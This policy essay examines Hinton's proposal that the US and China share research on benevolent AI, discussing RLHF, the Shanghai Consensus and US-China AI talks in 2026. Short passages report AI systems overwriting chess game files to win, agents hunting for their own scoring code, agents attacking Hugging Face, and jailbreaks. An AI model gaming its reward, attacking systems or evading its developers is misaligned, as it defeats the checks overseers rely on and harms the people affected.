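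Verification and protocols are safe to share largely because they produce little new knowledge about how to build AI. Hinton's network would exist to produce that kind of knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues allow for something close to this. They say a state could share a technique that reliably stopped AI from copying and improving itself without human approval, provided that it lowered the global risk and revealed no sensitive information. That condition is roughly the independence claim, so they leave open whether the claim holds for any given technique.

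### The method that made chatbots useful

The best-known evidence against the independence claim is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to write answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017 for goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. Specifying such goals is a central problem in alignment.

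RLHF also proved commercially valuable. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach. Bucknall and colleagues cite RLHF as an example of safety work that also improved performance.

RLHF made models much more useful by teaching them to follow instructions. Someone defending Hinton could fairly say that it didn't make them smarter, since GPT-3 already had most of the knowledge and the feedback taught it to answer questions instead of continuing the text. But a government in a race cares about what its AI can do for it, so a country that had kept RLHF secret in 2022 would have given up a real advantage by sharing it with a rival.

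Research aimed more narrowly at benevolence could have the same side effect. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) mentions an experiment in which AI systems cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files. The OpenAI agents also cheated when they went looking for their own scoring code in July 2026. A training method that removed the fixation on reward behind this cheating would make takeover less likely if that fixation could one day lead an AI to seek control. It would also give companies agents that did their work properly, which customers would pay for.

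RLHF is weaker evidence that such methods produce benevolence. Bucknall and colleagues point out that models trained with it can still be jailbroken, meaning that users can write prompts that get around the training. RLHF trains a model to give answers people approve of, which is not the same as making it care about people. It therefore shows that a partial alignment method can raise capabilities, but not whether a method that achieved the benevolence Hinton wants would raise them as much.

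Another part of Hinton's plan ties benevolence to capability more directly. He told One Decision that those with the most resources should build "really powerful AIs that are benevolent" to keep control of the malicious ones that bad actors make. He similarly told TMTPost that only other AI mothers could restrain a rogue AI mother. These guardians would have to be at least as capable as the systems they guard against. A government could share the method that made its guardian kind while keeping secret what made it powerful, but the need for a strong guardian would give it a new reason to stay ahead in capability.

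### What can be said for Hinton

In Shanghai, Hinton suggested only that research on benevolence is moderately independent of research on capabilities, and that may be enough for his argument. In the worked example, sharing could still be worthwhile if it raised the discoverer's chance of losing the race by several percentage points, so a method could be worth sharing even if it gave rivals a fair amount of capability.

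Sharing a method that improves everyone's AI also doesn't necessarily change who is ahead, which is why Bucknall and colleagues treat advancing the frontier and helping a rival catch up as different risks. If both countries gain equally, the leader loses only the extra lead it would have had by keeping the method to itself. That loss may be small if the rival would soon have worked out the method anyway, as often happens in a field that publishes so much. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

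The institutes could also choose what to send. A list of techniques that failed, or a warning that a certain kind of training data makes models deceptive, would save a rival months of work and reveal very little. The Americans made this sort of choice when they told the Soviet Union about permissive action links.

This reply works best for simple findings, and Hinton says that one of the simplest, choosing better data, won't solve the whole problem. A technique that did solve it might require detailed knowledge of how the most advanced models learn. Officials deciding whether to release it would have to guess how much of that knowledge a rival could extract. They would have no colleague on the other side to ask, and it would usually be safer for their own careers to assume that the rival could extract too much.

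## How far rivals have cooperated since the speech

An official who fears that a rival will learn too much from a safety method can decline to share it. By early December 2026, sixteen months after Hinton's speech, neither the United States nor China had announced giving the other a method for making AI benevolent. This is weaker evidence against Hinton's argument than it might seem, because nobody has a method that works. But partial methods exist, and so do institutions that could exchange them.

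### What scientists have shared

Hinton arrived in Shanghai four days before his speech for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that leading computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada began in 2023. The meeting ended with the Shanghai Consensus, which he and more than twenty others signed. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* lists signatories including Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety in the United States. The signatories warned that future AI systems may deceive people and escape their control, and that some current systems already show a tendency to undermine their developers' safety efforts.

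Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, sets out the Consensus's three requests. The first is that developers test their models thoroughly before release, have outsiders test them too, and warn governments about any model that crosses a dangerous threshold, such as being able to help an amateur make biochemical weapons. The second is that countries agree on red lines for AI development and create a body in which their safety agencies would share information about risks and standardise their tests. The third is that scientists and developers invest in systems that are safe by design.

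The proposed body looks a lot like the network Hinton called for the next day, but its members would exchange warnings and test results about dangerous AIs, not the methods for training safe ones that Hinton wants countries to share. Red lines also require some way of checking that everybody respects them, whereas a country can use a training method from abroad without any such check.

Hinton returned to the idea of an international body on 13 October 2026, when he, Bengio and hundreds of others signed an open letter asking for one that would set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Containment means keeping a dangerous model where its developers put it, whatever its goals. In Shanghai, Hinton asked for AI that people would not need to contain, because he thinks a superintelligent one would persuade people to release it. Containment makes more sense for today's models, which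 can hack but are only about as persuasive as people.

The letter also asks more of governments than the Shanghai proposal does. The network in that proposal would let each country ignore what the others sent. A containment standard does much less good if some developers ignore it, since a model that escapes in one country can attack computers in any other. Somebody would have to check that developers complied, and Hinton doubts that countries would let inspectors in.

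Most sharing of methods happens through publication, which doesn't require governments to agree. OpenAI and DeepMind published their work on RLHF in 2017, so Chinese developers could read it as soon as American ones could. Research also travels from China to the US. At the conference where Hinton spoke, the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a group of safety projects called SafeWork. In one, researchers tested 18 leading models for warning signs of dangers such as strategic deception, self-replication and collusion. In another, they used safety-focused reinforcement learning to train a model called SafeWork-R1, which they claim developed "intrinsic safety reasoning".

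SafeWork-R1 is the closest match to Hinton's forecast, because a laboratory in one rival country described a way of training safer AI and researchers in the other could learn from it. The match is still not very close, partly because a model can reason well about safety and still have the wrong goals. More importantly, there is no sign that anyone in Beijing wanted to keep the work secret. Hinton's forecast is about a discovery so valuable that a government might be tempted to keep it secret, and open publication of less valuable work doesn't test that.

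In Hinton's design, a country that receives a technique can't inspect the foreign model it came from. Chinese companies' preference for open models could help with this problem. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), China is trying to spread cheaper, open-source models around the world, while most of the leading American companies keep their designs secret. If a technique developed on an open Chinese model failed on an American one, the Americans could examine the Chinese model to find out why, but Chinese researchers usually couldn't do the same with an American model.

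### Institutions with China and institutions without it

An international network of safety institutes already existed when Hinton proposed one. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union founded it in November 2024. China was not a founding member. Most of the founders are allies or close partners of the United States, so their cooperation is poor evidence that rivals will cooperate.

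China has a body that could join such a network or work with its members. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of leading Chinese institutions, first appeared at an AI summit in France in February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. In Shanghai that July, it ran the conference's first plenary session on safety. An official from China's economic planning agency said there that the institutions had founded it with government support. According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before.

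The same session produced a new version of the voluntary safety commitments that Chinese AI companies sign. The 22 signatories now promise to contribute to international exchanges of best practice in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The exchanges on reducing risk could in principle cover training methods. So far, though, the companies have published only rather general descriptions of how they carry out their commitments, and a foreign institute would learn little from these descriptions.

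China's government also used the conference to present a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, including mutually recognised safety tests, sharing information about threats, and investing more in making AI safe and understandable. These would all be useful to Hinton's network, because an institute in Beijing can't judge an American technique without a test that both sides trust. But the plan doesn't propose that countries develop and exchange ways of making AI benevolent. It came out under the conference's name and doesn't say who would carry it out. It gives the main role to the United Nations, whereas a White House plan published two days earlier emphasised American leadership in setting global standards.

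The proposal that has advanced furthest is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang announced at the ceremony where Hinton spoke. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. The agreement refers to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Speakers at its launch emphasised the widening gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it.

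That purpose is reasonable, but it differs from Hinton's. His network needs members that have very smart AI to experiment on. Of the six founders that Xinhua names, only China is near the frontier of AI. The others could gain access to Chinese technology and some influence over the rules, but they could contribute much less to research on superintelligent AI.

### Hinton's narrower forecast

By the end of 2025 Hinton no longer expected the United States and China to start the collaboration together. He hoped that China would begin with Singapore, South Korea and some European countries while Trump was in power. This is much weaker than the claim that rivals will share their research. China has some reason to keep its methods from the United States, its main competitor for the smartest AI. It has less to fear from Singapore, so sharing with Singapore would be easier, but it would also be weaker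 evidence that rivals will share.

The narrower forecast might still describe the better plan. If a Chinese and a South Korean institute exchanged methods for a few years, the United States could see whether the exchange had leaked anything important before deciding whether to join. South Korea and Singapore could also pass on what they learned to the United States, since all three helped found the existing network. But American officials might then refuse to tell either country anything they didn't want Beijing to hear.

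Neither group of countries has clearly taken this route. The European countries, Singapore and South Korea joined a network that began without China, and China has put its diplomatic effort into an organisation aimed mainly at poorer countries. Xinhua names six founders of that organisation, and none of them is Singapore, South Korea or a member of the European Union.

Hinton remains more hopeful about Beijing than about Washington. 观察者网 translated his November 2026 interview with PBS under a headline to the effect that China understands AI much more deeply than the American government does. A Chinese outlet had an obvious reason to pick that line, but it has some independent support. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese scientist who briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at the Shanghai conference that an AI that controlled its own training could exceed "the boundaries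 of human forecasts and control."

On that visit, Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. Official accounts of the meetings mention AI safety but don't specify which dangers the participants discussed. They show that senior Chinese officials were willing to listen to him, but not that he persuaded them.

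### Washington and Beijing in the autumn of 2026

The American and Chinese governments were quite suspicious of each other going into their September 2026 summit. Trump kept saying that the country that leads in AI "wins", and argued that regulation could let China overtake the United States. His government accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. The Chinese government replied that the United States was suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly.

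Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, which Hinton supported, met the same suspicion. Amodei wanted the United States to slow China's progress too, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chip sales. But he also wrote that pacing AI development globally "will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the proposal a Cold War playbook.

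Amodei's combination of chip controls and cooperation makes some sense, because a country that is well ahead can slow down without losing its lead, and the controls are meant to keep the United States well ahead. But for Beijing, the offer of cooperation comes with a policy of holding China back. Judging by the model by Stafford and colleagues, chip controls that kept China slightly behind might also make it more reckless. They would also give China another reason to see an American safety proposal as an attempt to keep it behind.

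Just before Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China held what Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes as their first AI dialogue, as part of their regular trade negotiations. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and on another round of the dialogue by November. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each government would have to tell the other.

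Rivals could use an incident channel to warn each other that an AI had escaped its developers' control, which is something Hinton cares about. If American agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face broke into Chinese computers, a quick message might also stop Beijing from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. But the Chinese would learn only what had gone wrong, not how to train an AI that wouldn't do it.

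In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, came nearer to Hinton's forecast than any other American official has. He said he expected the dialogue "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange ways of keeping people in command of AI. If this happened, the rivals would be sharing safety methods but not their attempts to make AI benevolent, although good tests are needed to find out whether such attempts have worked.

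Nine days later Trump and Xi met again, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's official account of their meeting records that Trump also called for cooperation on AI, but it describes no specific safety mechanism.

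Afterwards, Bessent highlighted a result on weapons, saying that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives his account at some length but does not mention an exchange of testing methods or a separate November session of the dialogue. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that a week later neither government had explained how the military pledge would work.

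This is awkward for Hinton's theory, because he had ruled out cooperation on autonomous weapons. He had also ruled it out on cyberattacks, but before the September talks the United States wanted to discuss joint monitoring of attacks directed by AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The two governments have made a pledge and considered working together on subjects where he expected no cooperation, but they have yet to share research on keeping AI benevolent, the one subject where he expected them to do so happily.

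Part of the explanation is that the military pledge demands little of either side. Each can keep building autonomous weapons and decide for itself which actions count as major, and the other has no way to check. Sharing a training method would also commit neither side to anything, but it would give away knowledge that nobody could take back. Hinton sorted the issues by whether the rivals' interests coincide, but governments also seem to care about how much they would have to give away.

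The two countries gave each other very little that week. Shortly before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Jensen Huang had also just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. American researchers who worked closely with a Chinese safety institute could expect similar suspicion.

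### Are small steps worth anything?

Before the September summit, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi only needed to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries." By that modest standard, the autumn went fairly well. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the summit made no major breakthroughs, but it set up regular contact between officials. The article quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, who saw value in this contact because it could make relations less dependent on the two leaders.

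Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in their title that "before the first AI crisis", Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Officials who talk every few months are more likely to believe each other's warnings. For Hinton's purposes, the warnings might matter most, because they could persuade governments that don't yet believe in the danger. An unexpected report from a rival about an AI that had evaded its developers would be hard to dismiss as marketing by an AI company. A suspicious government might still dismiss it as a trick, but regular talks would make that less likely.

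Sceptics can reply that earlier small steps by the two countries have not led to larger ones. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, officials were again talking about a first dialogue, and the leaders were again promising human control over weapons.

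The sceptics' best argument is that the two governments chose to leave out even methods that would reveal almost nothing and take almost no effort to send. Hinton regards some of these as useful, such as keeping harmful material out of training data, and a government that wanted its rival's AI to be safer could have started with them. Hinton's defenders can answer that officials don't need to send what researchers already publish. This is probably true of most existing methods, but it will stop being true if a laboratory finds a much better one and its government tells it not to publish.
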